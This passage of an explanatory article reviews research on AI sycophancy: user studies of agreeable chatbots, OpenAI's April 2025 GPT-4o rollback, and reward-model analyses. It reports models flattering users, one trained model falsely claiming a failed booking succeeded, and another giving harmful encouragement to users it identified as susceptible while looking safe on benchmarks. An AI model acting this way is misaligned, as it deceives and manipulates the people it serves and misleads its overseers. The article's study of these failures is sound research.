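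Other experiments point the opposite way. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one, whose answers were generated in the ordinary way and then stripped of any validating language in a second step. After one conversation about a conflict, 1,099 people who had used either chatbot did not differ significantly in how much they blamed the other person or took that person's perspective. In a longer experiment, users of the agreeable chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of a challenging one, but not significantly more than users of the neutral one. This suggests that criticism does affect people's views and produces part of the gap in Cheng and colleagues' results.

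The format may explain some of the disagreement. Atamer's participants received a single response, while Ibrahim's held a conversation. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people argued less with an AI than with a supposed human, and were more persuaded as a result. The AI's advantage disappeared when people received a message they couldn't answer. A single dissenting message may therefore be a poor test of how a challenging conversation affects people. The experiments also measured different things (confidence in a choice, blame, feeling in the right), so nobody can yet say how much of the one-point gap comes from each side.

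The agreeable chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment was realistic, in that GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users' actions at similar rates when the researchers gave them the same conversations without special instructions. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment on relationship problems with 438 people, in which a popular chatbot with its default settings affected people much as a deliberately validating one did.

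### Three weeks of advice

Researchers can learn little from a single conversation about people who consult a chatbot every few days. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks in the largest of their five main studies, which had 3,075 participants in total. One group used no AI. The others each had up to twelve conversations with an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. The topics were things a person might be unwise to do, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that approval could do real harm.

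Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take a personal problem to their chatbot and to close friends or family. They still preferred friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the agreeable group than in the neutral group. This difference appeared early and lasted. By the end, participants in the agreeable group were nearly as inclined to ask their chatbot as to ask close friends or family.

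People in the agreeable group were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 points compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They did not spend significantly less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think that the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group rated how well other humans understood them 0.56 points higher than how well the chatbot did. In the agreeable group, the gap was 0.13 points. This smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction, though this kind of analysis cannot establish which came first.

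Both effects are about a fifth of a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one from the neutral group would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The comparison doesn't show whether the agreeable chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. As Ibrahim and colleagues argue, small effects could still matter across hundreds of millions of users, but only if they persist, and three weeks is too short to tell whether they do.

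A separate experiment with 592 people looked at what happens just before someone turns to a friend. After one conversation with the agreeable chatbot, people expected to need more effort to make a chosen friend, relative or partner understand them, and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough. These effects were also small, but they suggest how agreement might displace other advice, because people who feel finished with a problem have less reason to raise it with someone who might object.

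### Why people chose the agreeable chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people try all three styles, unlabelled and in random order, and choose the one they most wanted to continue with. The agreeable chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say they picked their chatbot because it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice.

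An earlier experiment in the series found the same division. Users of the agreeable chatbot rated it higher than users of the neutral one rated theirs for emotional support, making them feel valued and giving them certainty, but not for information. A general rating of an answer can therefore combine how the conversation felt with how good the advice was, and a developer who collects only that rating cannot separate the two.

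This preference would be a strong training signal. If the other two styles shared the remaining choices equally, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the agreeable chatbot would be chosen over either one about 71% of the time. A reward model trained on such choices would score agreement higher, even though the people choosing did not think the agreeable chatbot gave better advice. This is an inference, since neither Ibrahim and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues trained a model on these preferences. A menu of styles would be a weak remedy, because most people who tried the alternatives still picked the agreeable chatbot.

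### Intentions, votes and the missing right answer

Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they should apologise, minutes after the advice, but didn't check whether they did. People may later apologise despite having felt justified, or fail to make amends they promised. The letters are closer to behaviour, but they were addressed to characters in a story. The intention to return was also self-reported. Ibrahim and colleagues paid a bonus for completing all twelve sessions, so their study can't show how often people would have come back by choice.

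The forum's verdicts are a rough measure of right and wrong. Its voters are self-selected, read only one side of the story, as the chatbot does, and probably reflect American norms. Cheng and colleagues report that their results held when they used the judgments of online crowdworkers instead, so unusual harshness on Reddit does not explain the results, though cultural bias still might.

The live experiment had no standard for judging who was right in each conflict. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts in which either party might have a reasonable case, partly so that participants' views could still change. They then randomly assigned whether the chatbot approved or disapproved of what the participant had done. Some approving chatbots must have been right, and some critical ones wrong. Becoming less willing to apologise was a mistake only if an apology was due. The experiment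 therefore shows that the side a chatbot takes affects how people judge their own conduct, but it cannot measure overreliance, because nobody knows when the advice was wrong.

Stanford (2026) summarised the research as showing that users became less empathetic. This claim goes beyond the ratings of rightness and repair, and it fits poorly with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that a chatbot that agreed with users did not reduce their perspective-taking compared with a neutral one.

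### Support as a legitimate aim

Some people who describe a conflict want comfort, or the confidence to do something difficult that they have already thought through, rather than a verdict. Others blame themselves too readily, and a chatbot that told someone leaving a controlling partner to consider apologising could do harm. A chatbot that has heard only one side also has weak grounds for condemning the user, so withholding judgment can be more honest. Many of the 72% of answers that took no explicit stance may therefore have been appropriate.

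Feeling understood can also make people more open to others. Hruschka and Appel (2026) ran two experiments in which 1,035 US adults talked about politics with an AI. When the AI practised active listening, participants showed more intellectual humility and were more willing to talk to people with opposing opinions. A listener can show attention and understanding without saying the speaker is right.

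In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people felt better after each conversation with the agreeable chatbot, which approved of what they had done. But over three weeks, their intellectual humility was no higher than in the neutral group, and their emotional well-being was no better than with the neutral or challenging chatbot. They mostly gained the feeling of being understood by the chatbot. Comfort may be worth having for its own sake, but these results give no reason to think that a chatbot has to approve of whatever the user did to provide it.

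Cheng and colleagues' comparison with human advisers also weakens the defense that the models are being supportive. On the same requests, human advisers objected to the user's action in 19% of their answers, and the models did so in 3%. Kindness could explain gentler wording, but it would not explain why the models objected so much less often.

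## An assistant told to put accuracy first, and how users rated it

The critical chatbot in the Stanford experiments condemned whatever the user had done, so people may have had good reason to like it less. A fairer test of whether users mind being corrected would use an assistant that disagrees only when it has grounds to. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave a model instructions of this kind and compared its ratings with those of three more agreeable versions.

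### One model with four characters

All four versions ran on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. They differed in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that the user doesn't see. The accuracy-first prompt told the model to correct mistakes directly, point out flawed assumptions without being asked, change its position only for a genuine reason, and stay respectful. The mildly agreeable prompt told it to affirm the user's view before gently raising any concern. The strongly agreeable prompt told it never to say the user was wrong. The default version had no added instructions.

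Naveed and Fain first ran the four versions through published tests. In one test, the model answered questions that invite common misconceptions, and a user then repeatedly challenged its answer and argued for a different one. In another, the model read each side's account of the same quarrel, and the researchers counted how often it cleared both narrators of blame.

| Share of cases | Accuracy-first | Default | Mildly agreeable | Strongly agreeable |
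|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Right answer to exam questions, unchallenged | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a situation | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| Cleared both sides of the same quarrel | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| Warmer feedback if the user said they liked the work | 65.2% | 94.7% | 91.6% | 90.4% |

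The accuracy-first prompt made the model less likely to abandon a right answer under pressure, but it did not make the model better informed, since all four versions scored almost the same on the exam questions. The model also remained biased toward pleasing the user. Its feedback came out warmer more often than the roughly half of the time expected if it had ignored the user's opinion.

### What users thought of it

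Two hundred Americans then discussed three proposals with a randomly assigned version of the chatbot: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. After each conversation, they rated on five-point scales how respectfully the chatbot had treated their view, how much they trusted its information and reasoning, and how satisfied they were.

The accuracy-first version scored lower than each of the other three on respect and satisfaction, and lower than the default on trust. After adjustment for the topic and people's initial views, it scored below the default by 0.78 points on respect, 0.64 on satisfaction and 0.52 on trust (95% interval 0.25 to 0.78). Its average ratings were still positive, between 3.6 and 3.8, where 3 is neutral and 4 means "agree".

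Naveed and Fain call this an accuracy–approval gap and contrast it with an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. But the accuracy figures come from the published tests, and the ratings come from conversations about policy, which had no answer key, so no participant was choosing between a right answer and a wrong one. The experiment shows that a prompt that made the model more reliable on the tests made it less popular in the conversations, which Naveed and Fain acknowledge is a weaker finding.

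It is still a problem for a developer who relies on ratings. The strongly agreeable version gave up almost all its right answers when challenged, and people's ratings of it would not have revealed this.

People changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the versions. But compared with the default, the accuracy-first version moved people 0.36 points toward disagreeing with the proposal. All three statements called for a new rule or standard, and a model told to look for flaws in an argument may simply have raised more objections to them. If so, it made people more sceptical, but we can't tell whether it made their opinions more accurate.

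People's confidence in their opinions fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and in 3.6% of those with the default. Lower confidence would be desirable if people began overconfident, but the evidence is tentative because the overall difference between the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056).

### Feedback on an email

In a second study, 198 other people wrote two emails, one complaining to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote a first draft alone, got at least two rounds of feedback from one of the four versions, and revised the draft themselves. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the drafts from 0 to 5 with no information about which version had given the feedback.

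Email scores rose by an average of 0.34 points with the accuracy-first version, 0.29 with the default, 0.32 with the mildly agreeable version and 0.24 with the strongly agreeable one. Once the researchers accounted for the quality of the first drafts, final scores did not differ significantly between versions. People added about 15 words after accuracy-first feedback and 7 after mildly agreeable feedback, so franker comments seem to have made the emails longer but not measurably better.

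I don't read much into the equal scores, since almost two-thirds of the participants described their English as advanced and the emails were simple. All four versions were also told to help people improve their drafts by identifying problems with clarity, grammar and tone. Even the strongly agreeable version therefore had to find some fault, which probably narrowed the differences. Participants didn't rate the chatbot's trustworthiness or respectfulness, so we don't know whether frank feedback on an email lowers approval as much as disagreement about politics does.

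### The default was already agreeable

On three sets of two-choice questions, GPT-5.4-mini with no added instructions agreed with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time, whereas a neutral model would average 50%. Making it even more agreeable did not significantly raise its ratings for respect, satisfaction or trust.

One explanation is that people value agreement only up to a point, and the default had already reached it. Another is that the scale left little room for improvement, because the default already averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust. The study also had only about 50 people per version, which gave margins of error of roughly a quarter of a point either way. It could easily have missed a gain of 0.1 points, which a company would detect in an A/B test on millions of users.

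If the result holds, ratings like these would give developers little reason to make a model more flattering than the default, but would discourage them from making it less flattering. A model could therefore stay as agreeable as it is without anyone at the company wanting that.

### Disagreement or a colder tone

The accuracy-first prompt changed how often the model disagreed, but it also told the model to skip unnecessary praise, keep answers short and admit uncertainty. Earlier experiments found that readers have less confidence in short explanations and hedged answers, so brevity or hedging could have lowered trust even without disagreement. Naveed and Fain say they cannot separate the effects of disagreement and tone.

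In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot first described both benefits and risks, then asked for the participant's opinion. For half the participants, it adopted that opinion and argued only for it. For the other half, it kept presenting both sides. Within each half, the chatbot praised some participants ("That's an excellent point!") and used a neutral, professional tone with the others.

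Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale, based on whether its answers felt artificial, insincere or designed to please.

| Perceived authenticity | Adopted the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| With compliments | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with users made a complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and a neutral one more authentic. One participant who got compliments and agreement compared the chatbot to a "yes man" whom people tend not to take seriously. Another, whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone, thought it agreed because he was making good points. Sun says in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* that people can often recognise excessive flattery, but quiet agreement is much harder to detect.

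The evidence for this is fairly weak. The pattern was only just significant (p = 0.033), and participants rated the complimentary chatbots just 0.16 points higher than the neutral ones on a scale of how warm, friendly and complimentary they were. Either people barely noticed the compliments or the neutral chatbots also seemed friendly. The effect on trust is even less direct. The researchers inferred it from a statistical model in which tone and agreement affect how authentic a chatbot seems, and perceived authenticity is associated with trust. They did not assign perceived authenticity at random.

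Content and tone also had separate effects. People felt more irritated and looked harder for flaws when the chatbot kept presenting both sides than when it agreed (2.75 points versus 2.09), and tone did not significantly affect this reaction. Compliments made the chatbot seem more like a social being, which was associated with higher trust. Content and tone could therefore both have contributed to the low ratings in Naveed and Fain's study, where the accuracy-first version challenged people and withheld praise.

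Other research supports a role for both style and content. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which a more conversational style led people to trust a chatbot more, even when its information was badly wrong. The live chats in the Stanford experiments point to content, since people trusted the agreeable chatbot more even though the critical one was also instructed to be empathic.

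Agreeing with users can also reduce their trust when they can see that the model is wrong. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an experiment with 100 people, those whose model agreed with incorrect claims relied on it only 58% of the time and said they trusted it less afterwards. When a chatbot agrees with users about a policy or a quarrel, they rarely get such a clear sign that something is wrong.

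Naveed and Fain's study did not include an assistant that holds to its position warmly. Sun and Wang's complimentary chatbot that kept presenting both sides came close, and people found it about as authentic as the neutral one that agreed with them. Several said they liked having their view acknowledged while also hearing others. In Hruschka and Appel's (2026) *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, every chatbot argued against the participant's most polarised political view, some firmly and others with more acceptance of the person's position. These conversations made people's views on the issue less polarised in both experiments. So warmth and disagreement can go together, though it remains untested whether a warm accuracy-first assistant would match the default's ratings.

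### How well-chosen examples can mislead

An assistant can also mislead people without using falsehoods or flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how this could happen even to someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence they receive. Its model uses Bayes' rule, a formula for how much new evidence should change a person's belief.

Their example is a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. A player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule behind them. People usually test a guess with examples that fit it, such as 8-10-12 for "even numbers going up by two". This is often sensible, but it fails when the true rule is broader than the guess, because the examples then fit both.

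Suppose a player is considering only two rules. She gives a 60% chance to the narrow rule, "even numbers going up by two", and 40% to the broad rule, "any three even numbers". The broad rule is true. Suppose also that one in five examples drawn at random under the broad rule goes up by two, while every example under the narrow rule does.

Bayes' rule can be written in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{narrow} \mid \text{example})}{P(\text{broad} \mid \text{example})} = \frac{P(\text{narrow})}{P(\text{broad})} \times \frac{P(\text{example} \mid \text{narrow})}{P(\text{example} \mid \text{broad})}$$

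The player starts with odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, in favour of the narrow rule. She tells the chatbot her guess, and it offers 8-10-12, which fits. She assumes the example is random. An example that goes up by two is five times as likely under the narrow rule (1 compared with 0.2), so her odds rise to 7.5, a probability of 88%. A second fitting example takes her to 97%, and a third to 99.5%. She is now almost certain of a wrong rule, although every example also fitted the true one.

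Her arithmetic is right, but she wrongly assumes that the examples were independent of her guess. The chatbot would have offered 8-10-12 whichever rule was true, so the example gives her no evidence about which one is, and she should have stayed at 60%.

If a chatbot picked examples at random under the true rule, the first one would have an 80% chance of not going up by two. A single example such as 2-8-14 would rule out the narrow rule. The chance of three misleading examples in a row would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

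If 100 such players guess in line with their beliefs, 60 guess the narrow rule and 40 the broad one. The agreeable chatbot gives each player an example drawn from the rule they guessed. All 60 in the first group see numbers that go up by two, and so do about 8 of the other 40. Those 68 players now give the narrow rule a probability of 88.2%, and the remaining 32 give it zero. The average probability is 0.68 × 88.2%, or 60%, the same as before the examples.

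Batista and Griffiths prove that this is no coincidence. For any rule *h*, the average belief after one example *d* is

$$\sum_d \frac{p(d \mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(d \mid h')\,p(h')} \times \sum_{h^*} p(d \mid h^*)\,p(h^*) = p(h)$$

The fraction is a player's belief in *h* after seeing *d*. The sum to its right is the chance of seeing *d* when the chatbot draws it from the player's guess, *h\**. That sum equals the fraction's denominator, so the two cancel and the average belief stays the same. With more examples, the 60 players become nearly certain of the wrong rule and the 40 become nearly certain of the right one, but no more players are right than before.

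### The number game with a real chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people, who played three rounds of the game with GPT-5.1. The true rule was that all three numbers had to be even. In each round, players saw an example, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The researchers told some versions of the chatbot how to choose the next example and gave the default version no such instructions.

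| How the chatbot chose examples | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default, no instructions on examples | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Players with the default chatbot found the rule a fifth as often as those given random examples, yet ended up more confident than they began. Their results were statistically equivalent to those of players whose chatbot deliberately confirmed their guesses. Uneven dropout may explain some of the gap between the default and random versions, but it is unlikely to account for a fivefold difference. Among players given random examples, 16% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those given confirming examples.

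The experiment doesn't show why the default version chose as it did. Training on human ratings may have taught the model to agree, but Batista and Griffiths also suggest that it may have treated the player's guess as a request for examples of it, or continued the pattern already in the conversation. The game is also abstract and has nothing at stake, unlike a belief about one's health or marriage.

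A fifth version of the chatbot had instructions to praise players' thinking enthusiastically, but none about which examples to choose. Of its players, 11.8% found the rule, twice the share for the default version. Praise therefore does not seem to have kept people from finding the rule, and a developer who removed only the flattery might leave the more harmful part of the behaviour in place.

Random examples helped most, but they also lowered players' confidence by more than half the scale. Batista and Griffiths did not ask how much people liked each version. If people dislike becoming less sure of themselves, they could rate an assistant lower for supplying impartial evidence, however warmly it speaks. That would partly explain the accuracy-first version's low ratings.

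Showing people counterexamples to their guesses was only half as effective as ignoring their guesses. A chatbot that always picks a counterexample still bases its examples on the player's guess. A player who gives up "going up by two" after seeing 2-8-14 may then guess "going up by six".

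## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' approval, and withdrew it within days because the model flattered people too much. Researchers who experiment on agreeable chatbots have to infer what training on people's preferences would do, but here OpenAI did the training, on the default model of a product with 500 million weekly users.

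### What Anthropic found in 2023

Sycophancy was already a known risk. Eighteen months earlier, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), a paper from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had investigated its causes. The assistants tested are long out of date, but the paper provided the main evidence available when OpenAI designed its update.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the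 top one. Raters also favoured truthful answers, all else being equal.

An advantage of six percentage points is small. If raters choose one of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives that answer a reward score 0.24 higher than the other's. But a reward model applies what it has learned to every answer it scores, so a slight preference among raters can become a constant pressure in training.

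The researchers also collected 266 misconceptions and prepared three kinds of reply to a user who stated one: a short correction without explanation, a longer correction with an explanation, and a persuasive agreement. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeable reply above the short correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions, those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, it scored the agreeable reply higher 45% of the time.

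The researchers picked each agreeable reply from 4,096 candidates to make it as convincing as possible, so these percentages do not describe ordinary answers. The 95% also partly reflects how little explanation the short correction gave. The 45% is more worrying because both replies in that comparison gave arguments.

Crowd workers mostly chose the explained correction too, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, and the mistaken belief was someone else's. If even these detached raters sometimes preferred the agreeable reply, more ratings from non-experts would probably not have solved the problem.

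During reinforcement learning against the reward model, Claude 2 became more inclined to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes, such as discussing a poem as if the wrong poet had written it. But when the researchers had an earlier version of Claude generate up to 32 responses and kept the one the reward model scored highest, the chosen responses were less likely to repeat users' mistakes or adopt their wrong answers. Sharma and colleagues noted that some sycophancy existed before reinforcement learning began, but that a reward model that strongly penalised it should have trained it out.

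### Training on simulated thumbs

Anthropic's raters were paid to compare two answers. A chatbot's users more often give a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which costs the company nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model learns from such ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, using other language models to play the users and rate its replies.

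The model learned to do whatever earned users' approval. In one scenario, it tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In a scenario resembling therapy, users who wanted support for a harmful habit rated the model highly when it encouraged them, so it learned to encourage them.

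Most real people would not reward harmful encouragement, so the researchers repeated the therapy scenario with only 2% of users rewarding it. The background text described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and gave them harmful encouragement, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The reward favours this behaviour when two groups want different things and the model can tell them apart. The result also held when the text did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

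Two attempts to prevent the problem partly failed:

- Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. It did improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks, so the model looked safer than it was.
- Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, the model stopped lying about the ticket and instead tried to talk the user out of the trip.

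Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests often showed no change after this training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original, presumably because the test questions contained none of the cues that triggered the behaviour.

These experiments are now two years old, and the largest model in them had 27 billion parameters. The researchers also designed the simulated users to reward bad answers. The study shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how much of it real users give. Unlike the experiments, OpenAI's system combined users' feedback with other rewards.

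### The release and the rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, is the company's main account of the event. OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals, which score whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, among other things. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory, a feature that carries information between conversations. It also added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

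OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company called this an early assessment. It gave no weights and no results for versions trained without the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so outsiders cannot check how much that signal contributed.

Before release, OpenAI put the update through offline tests on fixed sets of questions, safety evaluations, an A/B test and hands-on sessions with expert testers, which it calls "vibe checks". The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update on the basis of the offline and A/B results. None of the tests it used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy.

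| Date (2025) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Started the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model fell short, and changed its system prompt late that night to limit the effect |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its detailed account and called the launch "the wrong call" |

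The behaviour went beyond compliments. By the company's description, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

### The version called HH

For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers created many candidates for the April update and tested a handful on users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

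Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user in extravagant language. Three employees told the reporters that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in its post that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal review, but the newspaper's sources described a more specific warning than the company did.

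Once HH was public, people posted examples of its flattery. When somebody mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not be typical, and the A/B test suggests that many others were content. The difference may arise because people comparing screenshots can see that everybody gets the same compliment, which a person rating a single answer can't see.

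OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier that week, blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The return rate complicates this diagnosis, because coming back the next day is a longer-term signal than a thumbs-up and it also favoured HH. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that the company tracks the return rate because it shows that ChatGPT is useful. It may well show that, but people also return to a chatbot that makes them feel good, and the return rate doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

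OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March. The rollback removed the most conspicuous flattery, and OpenAI described GG's responses as more balanced, which was probably true compared with HH. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because an earlier version would have lacked improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

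### How a second reward changes the result

Adding a reward for user approval can make a model more agreeable, even if nothing else changes. In an invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.9 on the main reward and 0.5 on approval, while an agreeable answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer scores higher on the main reward alone, but when the two rewards are averaged equally, the agreeable answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.70.

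The ranking switches when approval gets about 43% of the weight, but the model changes well before that point. Training shifts probabilities gradually instead of picking a single winner. For the training objective described earlier, with its penalty β for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result is

$$\text{new probability} \propto \text{starting probability} \times e^{\text{total reward}/\beta}$$

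The last column below assumes that the model starts by giving each answer half the time and that β is 0.1.

| Weight on user approval | Candid answer's reward | Agreeable answer's reward | Agreeable answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 5% |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.66 | 17% |
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.72 | 45% |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 62% |

When the approval reward has a weight of 20%, the candid answer still scores well above the agreeable one, but the model gives the agreeable answer more than three times as often as it would without that reward. A developer who checked only which answer scored higher would see no problem until the weight passed 43%. The example also fits OpenAI's description of how its primary reward had held sycophancy in check, since any added reward weakens the primary reward's influence.

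In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training has this effect in general. If training optimizes only weakly for the reward, a model becomes more likely to endorse a user's false belief exactly when agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. If it optimizes strongly, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can produce the same effect, even when correcting answers score higher on average.

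The size of the shift also depends on how often the model agreed with a false claim before training. If it agreed with probability *p*, the early shift is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). That product is 0.25 for a model that agreed half the time and about 0.02 for one that agreed 2% of the time, so the same reward gap shifts the first model about 13 times as much. Training on approval should therefore do less damage on well-known facts than on questions where the model's answers vary, which probably include most personal advice.

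Shapira and colleagues then measured how often public reward models score agreement with a mistaken user above correction. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers to these questions and kept the highest-scoring one, the selected answers became more sycophantic as the number of candidates grew. On the remaining questions, they became less so. The researchers had instructed a model to agree or to correct, so the 30% to 40% may not hold for answers that a chatbot writes without such instructions.

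They also conjecture that the worst ratings come from people who rate answers to their own questions, because these people may favour answers that agree with their mistakes. An independent rater has no such reason to favour agreement unless they hold the same belief. ChatGPT users who give a thumbs up or down are rating answers to their own questions, which would make their feedback a riskier reward than comparisons by paid raters. Nobody has tested this directly, though it would explain why adding users' feedback upset the balance that the older rewards had kept.

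The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief, just large enough to keep agreement from increasing during training. In the invented example with equal weights, a penalty of 0.05 points would return the agreeable answer to its starting share of 50%. That is a modest goal, since the main reward alone would have cut the share to 5%. The proposal is theoretical, and it needs a detector that can identify when a user is wrong and when an answer endorses the error. A model trained against an unreliable detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

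### What OpenAI promised and what followed

OpenAI's two statements contained a long list of promises. The most important was to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. The company also said it would:

- add sycophancy tests to its review before each launch
- give more weight to hands-on testing
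- try some models on volunteers first
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations
- let users choose between several default personalities.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, and that users could later choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly". Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a compilation of benchmark results, lists sycophancy scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for the version that reasons before it answers. The GPT-5 scores, which like the GPT-4o score appear to come from OpenAI's own testing, are 64% and 72% lower, but they don't show which of the promised changes caused the reduction.

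It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has blocked a launch because a model was too agreeable, since the public doesn't see candidates that fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's safety tests, describes alignment tests that the model had to pass before employees could use it widely. OpenAI introduced these tests because of the model's hacking abilities, and the card's main alignment results concern whether the model respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope. The card also reports that Astra did better than its predecessor on tests of emotional reliance for users under 18. Emotional reliance is related to sycophancy, but a model can discourage dependence and still agree with a bad plan.

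Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model's sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. The phrase usually refers to someone who dampens other people's enthusiasm, so Anthropic seems to be watching for overcorrection as well.

### What a sycophancy score can miss

A low sycophancy score on a developer's test is reassuring only if the test is valid. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five ways researchers measure sycophancy, and criticised the field for not studying whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Two developers could therefore both report a reduction in sycophancy but have measured different things.

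Many tests count how often a model changes a right answer after the user suggests a wrong one. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that this rate depends on how strongly the user's claim influences the model and on how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. They measure both on the same scale, the logarithm of the odds between the two answers. The model adopts the suggested answer only if

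$$\text{push from the claim} \geq \text{lead of the model's own answer}$$

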